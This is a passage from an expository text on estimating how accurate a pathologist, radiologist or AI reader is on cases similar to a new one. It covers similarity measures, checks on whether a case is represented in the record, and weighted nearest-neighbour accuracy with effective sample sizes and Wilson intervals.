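A record can contain many cases but few independent ones. Olayinka's data contained 1,144 points where the pathologists and the AI system either detected a nucleus or did not. The points came from 52 small areas on five slides, each from a different patient. Nuclei on the same slide share tissue, staining and scanner, so a reader who does badly on one may well do badly on its neighbours.

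One of Olayinka's models estimated that the AI system would agree with a new pathologist on 57.9% of the points, with a 95% interval from 56.7% to 59.1%. Leaving out one slide at a time produced estimates from 49.9% to 64.6%. The interval is narrow because it covers only uncertainty about the next pathologist on these same slides, while someone with a new case needs to know the uncertainty about the next patient. These figures also measure agreement rather than accuracy, since the AI system and the pathologist can agree and both be wrong.

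A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much information such a record contains. If n items come in groups of m, and the correlation between verdicts in the same group is ρ, the record is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent items. With 1,144 points in five groups of about 229, a correlation of only 0.05 reduces the record to the equivalent of about 92 independent points. At a correlation of 1, it would be worth five.

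Multiple entries from one patient are especially a problem for local accuracy, because the 20 points most similar to a new one may all come from the same slide. They then provide an amount of evidence closer to one past case than to 20. Each entry therefore needs a patient identifier, and a simple precaution is to allow only one neighbour per patient.

### The PERFORMS test sets

Few readers have a record that meets all these requirements, but British mammogram readers come close. Everyone who reads mammograms for the National Health Service's screening programme has to take part in the PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening) scheme. Each test set contains 60 women's mammograms, chosen to be challenging and to include many cancers. Readers mark suspicious areas and rate them from 1 to 5, then receive feedback comparing them with everyone else.

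An AI system can take the same test. *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a comparison of Lunit's system with 552 people, 68% of the programme's readers, on two of the sets.

Taib and colleagues extended the comparison to ten sets and 1,258 people. Lunit paid for the research but had no part in producing the paper. The reference standard was a biopsy result or a normal follow-up after three years, and the researchers stated the software version and threshold. People completed 7,015 readings of a whole set, an average of between five and six sets, or about 335 women, per person. Several hundred people judged each case, so the difficulty of each image can be measured.

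The sets are less useful for judging a reader's accuracy on rare kinds of case. Across all ten sets, only 90 of the 1,200 breasts were extremely dense, an average of nine per set. About a quarter of all the breasts had cancer, so if the proportion was similar among extremely dense ones, a reader would see only two or three such cancers per set.

Test conditions also differ from daily work. Readers know that a test set contains many cancers, and Taib and colleagues note that this can make them recall more women than usual, an effect unlikely to apply to AI. The average human reader cleared 79.2% of the breasts without cancer in PERFORMS, whereas first readers in Kelly and colleagues' screening data cleared 95.2% of the women without cancer. The test cases were also harder, so knowing that the set contains many cancers probably explains only part of the gap. A human reader's PERFORMS results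 are a better guide to which kinds of case she finds difficult than to how often she is wrong at work.

*Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* tested 35 people and an AI system on a shared test set from the Australian BREAST platform. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* used another shared set of 1,829 exams from six European institutions, with 9,843 readings by 39 people.

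### Five ways to measure similarity

A similarity measure determines which entries in the record count as neighbours. For example, a dermatologist might have to decide from a photograph whether a 6 mm wide mole on a 45-year-old patient is a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

The simplest approach is to have clinicians list the features that matter and calculate the Euclidean distance, which is the ordinary straight-line distance. The features need scaling first. Suppose one past patient was 60 with a 6 mm mole, and another was 45 with a 9 mm mole. Without scaling, they are 15 and 3 units away, so the second looks much closer. If someone had recorded age in decades, the distances would be 1.5 and 3, and the order would reverse. Dividing each difference by that feature's standard deviation s_j removes the dependence on units:

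d(x, y) = √( sum over features j of ((x_j − y_j) / s_j)² )

With standard deviations of 15 years and 3 mm, both past cases are 1 unit away. This measure assumes that the clinicians listed the right features and that one standard deviation of age matters as much as one standard deviation of width.

Euclidean distance doesn't work well for categories such as the part of the body. Gower distance, which the statistician John Gower proposed in 1971, handles both numbers and categories. For a number, it divides the difference between the two cases by the feature's range. For a category, it uses 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. It averages these values across features, leaving out any feature that is missing for either case.

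Gower distance gives categories a lot of weight. Suppose the new mole is 6 mm wide and on the back of a 45-year-old with no family history of melanoma, and the record covers a range of 80 years in age and 20 mm in width. A 6 mm mole on the arm of a 49-year-old without a family history has a distance of (0.05 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.26. A 14 mm mole on the back of a 77-year-old without a family history has a distance of (0.4 + 0.4 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.20, so it counts as more similar, though few dermatologists would agree. Plain Gower distance assumes that a mismatch in any category matters as much as the largest possible difference in age, and anyone who doubts that should weight the features differently.

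Embeddings allow cases to be compared without a list of features. A neural network converts each image or text into a long series of numbers, and software compares two series, often by the angle between them. The comparison can reflect colours and textures that nobody thought to write down. The method assumes that what the network learned to represent is relevant to the reader's mistakes, but a network may place two photographs close together because they came from the same camera.

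For a learned distance, the analyst uses the record to find weights that bring together cases the reader tends to get right and separate them from cases the reader tends to get wrong. This assumes that the record contains enough errors to learn from. A reader with 95% accuracy makes only 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and a flexible method can fit accidental features of those errors. The analyst should therefore learn the weights on one part of the record and estimate accuracy on another.

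The last option compares cases by the reader's confidence and ignores the image. If the dermatologist is 70% sure, the neighbours are past verdicts on which she was about 70% sure. This is easy to compute and works for any reader who gives a confidence score. It assumes that two verdicts with the same score are equally likely to be wrong, however else the cases differ. That would be a poor assumption for the medical interns described earlier, whose confidence explained only 2% of the variation in their accuracy on difficult cases.

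### Similarity should track the reader's errors

A similarity measure here should find cases on which the reader is about as likely to be wrong as on the new one. Visual resemblance can be a poor guide to this, because almost identical images may differ in the one detail that misleads this reader, and very different images may mislead the reader for the same reason.

The right measure of similarity can differ between readers of the same images. In the PERFORMS data, Lunit's system failed to locate 13 of the 328 tumours. The median human miss rate for those 13 was 62.6%, compared with an average of about 17% for all tumours, so people tended to find them hard too. But only 9% of people missed the 17 mm tumour that the AI system scored too low. A measure that groups tumours by how hard people find them would class that tumour as easy, which would be wrong for the AI system.

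For some AI readers, one can derive a similarity measure from the model itself. Schulam and Saria do this with Resampling Uncertainty Estimation (RUE), which estimates how much a model's prediction would change if the developers had trained it on a slightly different sample of cases.

Retraining the model many times would answer that question directly but slowly, so RUE approximates the retraining. It draws a random sample of the training cases with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It then uses calculus to approximate the parameters the model would have learned from that sample, and uses them to predict the new case. It repeats this many times and takes the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty score.

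Schulam and Saria show that with many training cases, the squared score is approximately

σ²(x) ≈ sum over training cases i of r_i² × k(x, x_i)

Here r_i is the residual, the difference between the model's prediction and the true value for training case i. The kernel k is a weight that depends on how similar the model makes that case to the new one:

k(x, x_i) = [ g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x_i) ]²

The vector g(x) lists how much the prediction for x would change with a small change in each of the model's parameters. The matrix H describes how tightly the training data constrain those parameters. The weight is large when the same parameter changes would affect both predictions, especially if the data constrain those changes only weakly.

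For example, suppose a model predicts θx, where the slope θ is learned from three training cases at x = 1, 2 and 3. Then g(x) is x, H is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, and k(x, x_i) = (x × x_i / 14)². For a new case at x = 2, the weights are 0.02, 0.08 and 0.18. The training cases at 1 and 3 are equally far from the new case, but the one at 3 counts nine times as much because it does more to determine the slope. For a new case at x = 6, well outside the training data, every weight is nine times as large as at x = 2, and so is the squared score. The score therefore rises both when the model fits related cases badly and when the new case is unusual.

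Schulam and Saria tested RUE on eight standard data sets, using a small neural network that predicts numbers such as house prices. On most of the data sets and for most definitions of a large error, RUE was better at finding large errors than three alternatives, including one that used Euclidean distance to the training data. But on data from a power plant, no method did much better than chance.

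RUE measures how unstable a prediction is, not how likely it is to be right, so it does not estimate local accuracy. Its residuals also come from training cases, and they are too small if the model has memorized those cases. The method needs the model's parameters and training data, which a hospital that buys a commercial system is unlikely to have. Someone with both could keep the kernel as a similarity measure and apply it to verdicts on new cases. The result would no longer approximate retraining, but it would compare cases in a way that reflects how the model works.

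Nobody can calculate a kernel for a radiologist, so the practical substitute is to use features that studies have linked to human errors, such as breast density for mammograms or the size of the damaged area for strokes. Another option is to ask people to rate how alike two images look, which assumes that similar-looking images cause the same mistakes. Shared test sets make it possible to check this assumption. For a reader who misses 10% of all tumours, the ratings capture something about her errors if she misses 30% of those rated most similar to a tumour she has already missed, but not if she misses only 10% of them.

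### When two measures disagree

Suppose the dermatologist decides that the mole is harmless, and two analysts each look up her 20 most similar past cases. One measures similarity by scaled distance on age, width and the patient's history, and finds that she was right on 16 of the 20, or 80%. The other uses image embeddings and finds that she was right on 11, or 55%.

Only eight cases appear on both lists, and she was right on six of them. The difference comes from the other 12 on each list, where she was right ten times with the first measure and five times with the second. The clinicians' list had no entry for colour, but when the analysts look at the photographs, they find that the new mole is unusually pale and that most of the cases found only by the embeddings are pale too.

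The better estimate may be 55%, because pale melanomas may well be harder to recognize. But many of the pale photographs could also have come from one clinic that has a poor camera and sends the dermatologist its most difficult cases. If so, and the new photograph came from somewhere else, 80% might be closer. With 20 cases on each list, chance could also explain part of the difference.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn pointed out in the nineteenth century that any single thing has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes, each with a possibly different frequency. The mole is small and on a middle-aged patient, and it is also pale and in a photograph. Both percentages are correct for their own class, but neither is the one true frequency for this mole.

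Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. In the example, the narrowest class is the eight cases on both lists, which give 75%, but eight cases are too few to be reliable. His advice usually runs into this problem because narrower classes contain fewer cases. Wesley Salmon later proposed using the broadest class that no relevant feature divides further. The dermatologist would then separate moles by colour only if colour changes how often she is wrong. This supports choosing features for their connection with errors, but she needs enough past verdicts to identify them.

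No formula determines which similarity measure to use, but the choice shouldn't depend on the accuracy estimate it produces. An analyst who tries several measures and reports the most favourable result will overstate the reader's accuracy. If the true accuracy is 70% and five measures pick separate sets of 20 neighbours, the highest of the five estimates will average about 81.5%. In practice, measures share some neighbours, which reduces the overstatement but doesn't eliminate it. The analyst should write down the features, scaling, weights and number of neighbours before checking whether the past verdicts were right.

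Naming one or two reasonable alternative measures in advance and reporting all the results also helps. Olayinka did something similar by changing the assumptions, leaving out slides, and publishing the resulting range of agreement, which was about 42% to 65% without the algorithm's suggestions. For the mole, the report would give local accuracy as 80% with the chosen measure and 55% with the alternative. If the clinic accepts a verdict only when local accuracy is at least 75%, the decision depends on the measure, and a second opinion or a biopsy is the safer choice. If the two measures had given 88% and 83%, the clinic could accept the verdict without deciding which measure was better.

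## Checking whether the new case is represented in the record

Once an analyst has a record and a similarity measure, the next step is to check that the record contains enough cases like the new one. A search of a mammogram record for the 20 nearest neighbours always returns 20 cases, even if the new image is not a mammogram, so the analyst also needs to check how near those cases are.

### Training data and the record

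An analyst can compare a new case for an AI reader with the cases used to train it or with those in the record of its past verdicts, and the two comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose the developers trained a mammography system partly on women with breast implants, but a hospital left such women out of its record. The system may read their images well, but the hospital has no verdicts on them, so it can't measure the system's accuracy. Suppose instead that the hospital buys a scanner whose images look unlike any of the training images, and follows up 400 women scanned on it. The hospital can then count how often the system was right, even though it wasn't trained on such images.

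Comparing the new case with the record is the only way to tell whether local accuracy can be estimated. It is also the only comparison possible for a radiologist. For an AI reader, comparing the case with the training data can still give a useful warning when the record is small. In *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, Anthony Kelly (2026) proposes that developers describe the intended patients in a "model card", a standard summary of a system and its limits, and that health services verify it before use. A hospital without access to the training data could then at least check whether a patient belongs to the intended population.

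Researchers developed most of the methods below for training data. The same calculations work if the analyst uses the record instead.

### Feature ranges

The simplest check is whether each feature of the new case lies within the range found in the record. If every woman in the record was between 50 and 70, a woman of 45 is outside it. Nicora and colleagues turn this into a score:

density score = 1 − m_x / m

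Here m is the number of features, and m_x is the number on which the new case falls outside the borders of the data. Each class has borders on both sides, so a value in the gap between two classes also counts as outside. A case that is outside on 2 of 10 features scores 0.8, and the user chooses the lowest acceptable score. The method needs only a few stored numbers per feature, so a developer could supply the borders without releasing patients' data.

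In 2022, Nicora and colleagues tested this score on MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records. They trained a model only on men to predict which patients would die in hospital, then tested it on 3,166 patients, about 72% of them women. They accepted a prediction only if the patient passed the border check and the model had also been accurate on the patient's nearest neighbours.

| Group | Patients | Survival correctly predicted | Death correctly predicted | False alarms | Deaths missed |
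|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,166 | 2,658 | 31 | 30 | 447 |
| Accepted | 1,424 | 1,416 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected | 1,742 | 1,242 | 23 | 30 | 447 |

The published table lists 437 missed deaths among the rejected patients, ten fewer than the total of 447. The last row uses 447 because Nicora and colleagues state that every error was in the rejected group.

The model was right about every accepted patient and about 73% of the rejected ones. When Nicora and colleagues instead accepted the predictions with the lowest uncertainty, they accepted 2,139 patients, including 129 whose deaths the model had missed. But the two checks had mostly picked out patients who were very likely to survive. They accepted 1,424 patients, and only 8 of them died, so predicting survival for all of them would have been almost as accurate, at 99.4%. Nicora and colleagues report only the two checks combined, so the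 experiment doesn't show how much the border check contributed.

The checks accepted 44% of the women and 47% of the men, a small gap for a model trained on no women. One likely reason is that most women's measurements fall within the men's ranges. The score also gives every feature equal weight. If sex is one of 50 features, and a patient is outside the borders on that feature alone, her score drops only from 1 to 0.98. Anyone who suspects that a particular feature matters should check it separately, in this case by counting the women in the record.

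### Unusual combinations

A case can be ordinary on every feature and still be unlike anything in the record. Suppose a radiologist uses hand X-rays to judge whether children's bones are developing normally. The children in her record are on average 8 years old (standard deviation 2.5 years) and 128 cm tall (standard deviation 15 cm). A new patient is 11 years old and 110 cm tall, which is 1.2 standard deviations from the average on each feature. The record contains plenty of 11-year-olds and plenty of children who are 110 cm tall, but most children of that height are about five, and there may be no 11-year-olds among them. The border method would still give this child a perfect score of 1 because it ignores correlations between features, as Nicora and colleagues acknowledge.

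The Mahalanobis distance, named after the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, takes those correlations into account:

D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

The vector μ holds the average of each feature, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. For two features, with z₁ and z₂ as the distances from the average in standard deviations and ρ as the correlation, the formula becomes

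D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

If age and height have a correlation of 0.9, an 11-year-old who is 146 cm tall has a distance of 1.2, while one who is 110 cm tall has a distance of 5.4, even though both are equally far from the average age and equally far from the average height. If age and height followed a bell-shaped distribution, about 47% of children would be at least as far out as the taller child, and fewer than one in a million would be as far out as the shorter one. But doctors may order this X-ray because a child is short, so a real record could contain more such children than a bell-shaped distribution would.

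The Mahalanobis distance treats the record as a single cloud of cases around one average. If the record consisted of toddlers and teenagers with nobody in between, an 8-year-old would be close to the average, so the distance would be small even though the record has no similar cases. The formula also needs a good estimate of Σ, which usually takes many more cases than features. This is a problem for image embeddings, which can have hundreds of dimensions.

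### Distance to the nearest cases

Measuring the distance to individual cases avoids assuming that the data form a single cluster. In *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions*, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022) measure the distance from the new case to its kth nearest neighbour and compare it with the same distance for each case already in the data.

Their worked example has ten cases with two features, and k is 2. The ten radii, from smallest to largest, are 0.082, 0.147, 0.147, 0.161, 0.183, 0.183, 0.191, 0.191, 0.247 and 0.372. A new case with a radius of 0.30 would be more isolated than nine of the ten.

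To turn this rank into a probability, the user has to guess what share of the data are outliers and how uncertain that guess is. Shahbazi and Asudeh use 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. This puts the dividing line between ordinary cases and outliers at around the 80th percentile. The new case is at the 90th percentile, one standard deviation higher, so the probability that it is an outlier is 0.84. If the user had guessed 5%, the probability would be only 0.31. The rank is more reliable evidence than the probability because it doesn't depend on a guess.

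Shahbazi and Asudeh's own new case has a radius of 0.286 and therefore the same rank. Its features, 0.81 and 0.76, are well within the ranges of the ten cases (0.05 to 0.93 and 0.12 to 0.92). But among the ten, a high value on one feature goes with a low value on the other, and the new case is high on both.

In this example, the Mahalanobis distance and the distance to the neighbours disagree about which case is more unusual. The new case has a Mahalanobis distance of 6.7 from the average of the ten. The most isolated of the ten, with features of 0.93 and 0.12 and a radius of 0.372, has a Mahalanobis distance of only 2.7. It is somewhat farther from its neighbours than the new case is, but it fits the overall trend and the new case does not. For local accuracy, the distance to the neighbours is usually more relevant because the estimate will come from their verdicts.

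Shahbazi and Asudeh combine the outlier probability with a second one, the probability that the correct answers vary among similar cases. They assume the two are independent, so probabilities of 0.84 and 0.30 give a 25% chance that both problems are present and an 89% chance that at least one is. They report that models tended to perform worse as these combined scores rose. But the second probability doesn't measure the reader's accuracy, since a dermatologist could be right almost every time about a type of mole that is cancerous in half of patients.

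### The area of applicability

A distance is hard to use without a cut-off. In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) developed a cut-off for environmental maps, where a model trained on samples from some places predicts soil or plant life everywhere else. They define a model's area of applicability as the area where its cross-validation error holds on average. In cross-validation, researchers split the data into parts, called folds, and test the model on each fold after training it on the others.

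The method first standardizes the features and multiplies each by its importance in the model. It then divides the distance from the new case to its nearest training case by the average distance between training cases:

dissimilarity index = d_nearest / d_average

In Meyer and Pebesma's illustration, the nearest training case is 2.46 units from the new case and the average distance is 2.29, so the index is 1.07. To set the cut-off, they calculate the same index for each training case, measuring to the nearest case in a different fold, and take the 95th percentile. A new case above the cut-off is further from the data than almost all the cases used to measure the model's error, so that error may not apply to it.

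Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95th percentile after running 972 simulations in which they knew the true values across Europe. With that cut-off, the cross-validation error and the true error inside the area differed by 0.002 on average. In one simulation, the model predicted a quantity between 0 and 1 from 50 sample sites. Its typical error (the root mean square) was 0.08 in cross-validation, 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. Weighting the features raised the index's correlation with the true error from 0.62 to 0.71.

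The choice of folds matters when cases come in clusters. Meyer and Pebesma also simulated 500 samples in 50 tight clusters. With random folds, the cross-validation error was 0.021, because most test samples had close neighbours in the training data. With whole clusters held out, it was 0.039. Each figure was roughly equal to the true error in the area it applied to (0.024 and 0.043, respectively), but the lower figure applied to a much smaller area. The same problem arises when medical records contain several images per patient. The analyst should put all of a patient's images in the same fold and measure distances only between different patients.

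Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, describe the current cut-off as the highest index among the training cases after removing outliers, which are values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the 75th percentile. They point out that a single stray training case can bring a new case inside the area, so they count how many training cases lie within the cut-off distance of the new case. In their illustration, one new case has ten similar training cases, another has one, and a third has none. The second passes the original test, but little data supports a prediction for it.

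In Schumacher and colleagues' simulations, predictions tended to be more accurate where this count was higher. The count is especially useful for local accuracy because it is also the number of past verdicts the estimate can use. To adapt the method to a reader's record, the analyst should weight each feature by how strongly it affects the reader's errors.

Distance will probably predict a reader's errors less well than it did in these simulations, because readers also make many mistakes on familiar cases. Meyer and Pebesma made the quantity on the map a direct function of climate, so an unfamiliar climate was the main source of error. They expect a weaker relationship when the features predict the outcome poorly.

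### Conformal p-values

Conformal p-values offer a cut-off with a known false alarm rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, set aside part of the data and use the rest to build a score for how unusual a case is. The score could be the distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour, for example. They then score the held-out cases and the new case, and calculate

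p = (1 + number of held-out cases at least as unusual as the new one) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of held-out cases. If there are 199 held-out cases and three are at least as unusual as the new one, p is 4/200, or 0.02.

If the new case comes from the same source as the 199 others, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 200, so the chance that it is one of the four most unusual is 4 in 200. This relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the cases is equally probable. More precisely, *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) requires the ordinary new cases to be exchangeable with the held-out ones.

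This condition can easily fail. The organizers of the PERFORMS test sets deliberately chose challenging mammograms, so an ordinary screening mammogram isn't exchangeable with them. If a clinic's images have changed gradually since it collected the record, too many routine cases will get low p-values. The condition also fails when there are several images from one patient.

With n held-out cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), however strange the new case is. That minimum is 0.05 with 19 held-out cases and 0.005 with 199. A clinic needs at least 100 held-out cases to get a p-value below 0.01. If we treat the ten cases in Shahbazi and Asudeh's example as held-out cases, a new case more isolated than nine of them would have a p-value of about 0.18, which is weak evidence that it is unlike the cases in the record.

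Bates and colleagues stress that the false alarm rate holds only on average over possible sets of held-out cases. If many clinics each used 199 held-out cases and flagged p-values of 0.05 or less, their average false alarm rate would be 5%, but individual clinics' rates would mostly be between about 3% and 8%. A clinic with an unlucky set would keep the same high rate until it replaced the set. Bates and colleagues provide an adjusted p-value that protects against an unlucky set but makes real outliers harder to detect. Even at exactly 5%, a clinic that checks 1,000 ordinary cases will flag about 50 of them.

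A large p-value does not prove that the record represents the new case. The score may leave out the relevant feature, as a score based on age and breast density would for a woman with implants. Or the record may contain cases that are unusual for other reasons. Suppose 20 of the 199 held-out mammograms are unusual, and the new patient's implants make her image about as unusual as those. Her p-value would be about 0.1, even though none of the 20 women has implants.

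A small p-value doesn't prove that the new case is unrepresented in the record. If 1% of the cases in a record of 20,000 are of a certain rare type, a new case of that type may well get a p-value near 0.01 and still have 200 close neighbours. Because the p-value depends on how rare a case is, while the estimate of local accuracy depends on how many similar cases there are, an analyst should always count the neighbours as well.

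### Detectors for images and text

Machine-learning researchers call a case "out-of-distribution" if it comes from a different source or population than the training data. Many detectors for such cases use the AI reader's own confidence or internal features, so they compare the case with the training data, not with the record.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) separates "near" cases, such as a disease missing from the training data but seen in the same type of image, from "far" cases, such as a different type of scan. Near cases are usually harder for detectors to catch, and they are the bigger concern in a clinic because staff would probably notice the wrong type of scan anyway.

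Researchers don't use "near" and "far" consistently. *MARVEL* (2026) counts images from optical coherence tomography, a fundamentally different technique, as near and everyday photographs as far. A high score on "far" cases could therefore mean only that a detector can tell a medical image from an everyday photograph.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tested 40 methods on seven medical and industrial benchmarks and found that how well they detected foreign marks, such as ink, depended on the marks' colour. A hospital can't identify such marks from the scanner or site listed in the file. The researchers also swapped the colours in copies of the images to rule out other differences between the images as the cause. Methods based on a network's internal features lost more performance than those based on its confidence. A check that uses embeddings to measure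 similarity might therefore flag a mark in one colour and miss the same mark in another.

Some changes don't matter to the reader, while others are barely visible but cause errors. *TASTE* (2026) tries to separate harmless changes from harmful ones by how they affect the model's task. Its tests on general image collections ranged from unrelated images to tiny alterations designed to fool a classifier. Performance varied substantially between datasets and types of change, so a good average score doesn't show that a detector would work on a particular hospital's images.

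*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that improving detectors that rely on a classifier's confidence won't solve the problem, because uncertainty about the answer is different from unfamiliarity with the case. A classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own categories apart. One trained to separate healthy lungs from pneumonia may confidently assign an image of a third condition to one of the two, and the detector won't flag it. The same detector may flag a familiar but ambiguous image because the classifier's confidence is low.

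This objection is strong against using an AI reader's confidence to decide whether a case is represented. It is weaker against counting similar cases in the record, because the count doesn't treat confidence as a sign of familiarity. It is weaker still if clinicians or a separate network supply the features used to compare cases. The count can still be wrong if the similarity measure misses something important.

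For text, an obvious measure is the probability a language model assigns to the passage, with less probable passages counted as more unusual. But probability falls as a text gets longer, so a long, ordinary essay can look stranger than a short, peculiar one. The analyst needs to compare texts of similar length or use the average per word. A fluent essay on a common subject can also be highly probable even if the record contains nothing by that kind of writer. For a program that labels essays as machine-written, it would be sensible to check the writer's age and first language and the type of assignment against the record as well.

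### Atypical cases and overconfidence

Atypicality can also be a matter of degree. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, define the atypicality of a case x as

a(x) = −max over classes y of log P(x | y)

A case is atypical if it would be improbable in every class. An X-ray that looks unlike most healthy lungs is not atypical if it looks like many lungs with pneumonia. For images, Yuksekgonul and colleagues model the network's internal features for each class as a Gaussian, with the same covariance for every class. Under that model, the atypicality a(x) is half the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average, plus a constant. For text, they use the language model's probability of the passage.

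Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that models were less accurate and less well calibrated on more atypical cases. At similar levels of confidence, predictions on atypical cases were less accurate, so the models were more overconfident about them. The pattern held for image classifiers and for Alpaca 7B, an early open language model, when it classified texts such as news articles. They also proved that the pattern occurs in a simple statistical model and is stronger with fewer training cases.

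A common way to correct overconfidence is to divide a model's log-probabilities by a number called the temperature. With two possible answers, a temperature of 2 lowers a confidence of 90% to 75%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that atypical cases needed higher temperatures, so using a single temperature for all cases can improve average calibration while making it worse for some groups. They adjusted the temperature for atypicality and added a separate correction for each class.

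In a test on photographs of skin conditions, the method was 69% accurate for the skin-tone group with the lowest accuracy. Two ordinary temperature methods, one of which used a separate temperature for each skin tone, were 63% accurate for their best group. Changing the temperature never changes which diagnosis ranks first, so the gain in accuracy depended on the corrections for each class. It isn't clear how much atypicality contributed.

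These models are much weaker than current ones, so the size of the effect may have changed. In later work, simulations by Schumacher and colleagues support the idea that predictions get worse when there are fewer similar training cases, but *TASTE* treats some unfamiliar inputs as harmless to the task. Atypicality is a good reason to distrust a model's stated confidence until someone has checked it on similar cases. The same caution probably applies to people, since Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that human judgements of uncertainty can also be worse for atypical events.

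### Deciding what to do

If a case is unusual, the record provides little evidence either way about the reader's accuracy on it, and the reader may still be right. In a toy example by Shahbazi and Asudeh, a model labels two points that are both far from its training data, and it gets one right and the other wrong. Meyer and Pebesma note that a large distance doesn't necessarily mean a large error. In at least one benchmark, density alone predicted a model's errors poorly.

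A sensible procedure is to choose a cut-off distance in advance and count the past cases within it, at most one per patient. Someone who knows the field should then look at the five or ten nearest cases, because they may spot an implant or an ink mark that the similarity measure did not capture. If the checks give conflicting results, this inspection can often show why.

The number of similar cases needed depends on the decision. If a reader was right on all ten similar cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be as low as about 75%. That may be enough to choose which scans to review first, but not to skip a biopsy.

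| Result | What the analyst finds | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Represented | Enough similar cases from different patients for the decision, and no important difference on inspection | Calculate local accuracy from those cases |
| Thinly represented | A few similar cases, or neighbours mostly near the cut-off | Calculate a cautious estimate, report the number of cases and the uncertainty, and get another opinion if an error would be serious |
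| Not represented | No similar cases within the cut-off, or an important feature that none of the neighbours share | Give no figure for local accuracy, don't use overall accuracy instead, and ask a reader with a record on such cases or order another test |

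## Calculating accuracy on the most similar cases

If the record represents the new case, an analyst can estimate local accuracy as the share of similar past cases that the reader got right, with the closest cases counting most. Let c_i be 1 if the reader was right about past case i and 0 if the reader was wrong, and let w_i be the weight of that case. The estimate is

â(x) = (sum of w_i × c_i) / (sum of w_i)

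### Setting the weights

Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, cover three ways to set the weights. The simplest gives a weight of 1 to the k nearest cases and 0 to all others, so the estimate is just the percentage of the k neighbours that the reader got right. A fixed-radius rule gives a weight of 1 to every case within a chosen distance, however many there are. A kernel rule lets the weight fall gradually as distance grows. One simple kernel is

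w_i = 1 − d_i / h

where d_i is the distance to past case i and h is the bandwidth, the distance at which the weight reaches zero. Cases farther away than h also get a weight of zero.

The table applies this kernel to five past cases, with a bandwidth of 1.

| Past case | Distance | Weight w_i | Reader's verdict | w_i × c_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.0 | Right | 1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | Wrong | 0 |
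| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | Wrong | 0 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.4 | Right | 0.4 |
| E | 0.8 | 0.2 | Right | 0.2 |
| Total | | 3.0 | | 1.6 |

The weighted estimate is 1.6 / 3.0, or 0.53. With equal weights it would be 3/5, or 0.60. The weighted figure is lower because both of the reader's mistakes were on fairly close cases, while two of the three correct verdicts were on the most distant ones.

More distant cases must get less weight, but some descriptions of these methods leave this unclear. DESlib's *Modified Local Accuracy (MLA)*, a documentation page for a software library for choosing among classifiers, describes one method as weighting each classifier's output "by the distance". Multiplying by the distance itself would give case E the most weight and case A none.

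Weighting also makes the estimate more sensitive to mistakes in the reference standard. *META-DES* (2018) warns that methods of this kind are likely to go wrong when cases near the new one are mislabelled. If the reference answer for case A were wrong, the reader, who agreed with it, would have been wrong too. The weighted estimate would then drop from 0.53 to 0.20, and the unweighted one from 0.60 to 0.40. The reference answers for the few cases that carry the most weight are therefore worth rechecking.

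All of these rules assume that the reader's accuracy changes gradually as cases become less alike, a property Chen and Shah call smoothness. If a reader is right about 5 mm tumours 80% of the time, the rate for 6 mm tumours is probably similar, so results for one size help estimate accuracy for the other. But a rule built into an AI system, such as ignoring any spot under 5 mm, would make its accuracy change abruptly at that size. An estimate for cases on one side of that cutoff would then be misleading if it included cases from the other side.

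### Effective sample size

Five cases with unequal weights contain less information than five cases with equal weights. Suppose the verdicts are independent and the reader has the same probability a of being right on each neighbour. The variance of the weighted estimate is then

a(1 − a) × (sum of w_i²) / (sum of w_i)²

The variance for n equally weighted cases is a(1 − a) / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would be just as precise:

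n_eff = (sum of w_i)² / (sum of w_i²)

In the example, the squared weights add up to 2.2, so n_eff is 9 / 2.2, or about 4.1. The loss can be much larger. If one case has a weight of 1 and a hundred others each have a weight of 0.01, the effective sample size is only about 4.

An estimate from four cases is very uncertain. The standard error is √(0.53 × 0.47 / 4.1), or about 0.25. The usual approximate 95% interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, would run from 5% to 102%, and no reader can be right 102% of the time. The interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927 avoids this problem:

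( â + z²/2n ± z × √( â(1 − â)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here n is the effective sample size, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The example gives an interval from 17% to 86%, so the five cases don't show whether the reader is usually right or usually wrong about such cases. To narrow the interval to 20 percentage points, the analyst would need an effective sample size of about 90.

Effective sample size measures only how much chance affects the estimate, so the analyst should report the distances with it. If all five neighbours were at a distance of 0.8, each would have a weight of 0.2, and the effective sample size would be 5, higher than in the original example even though the neighbours are much less like the new case. The formula also assumes independent verdicts, so the analyst must use only one neighbour per patient, as described earlier.

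### Choosing the number of neighbours

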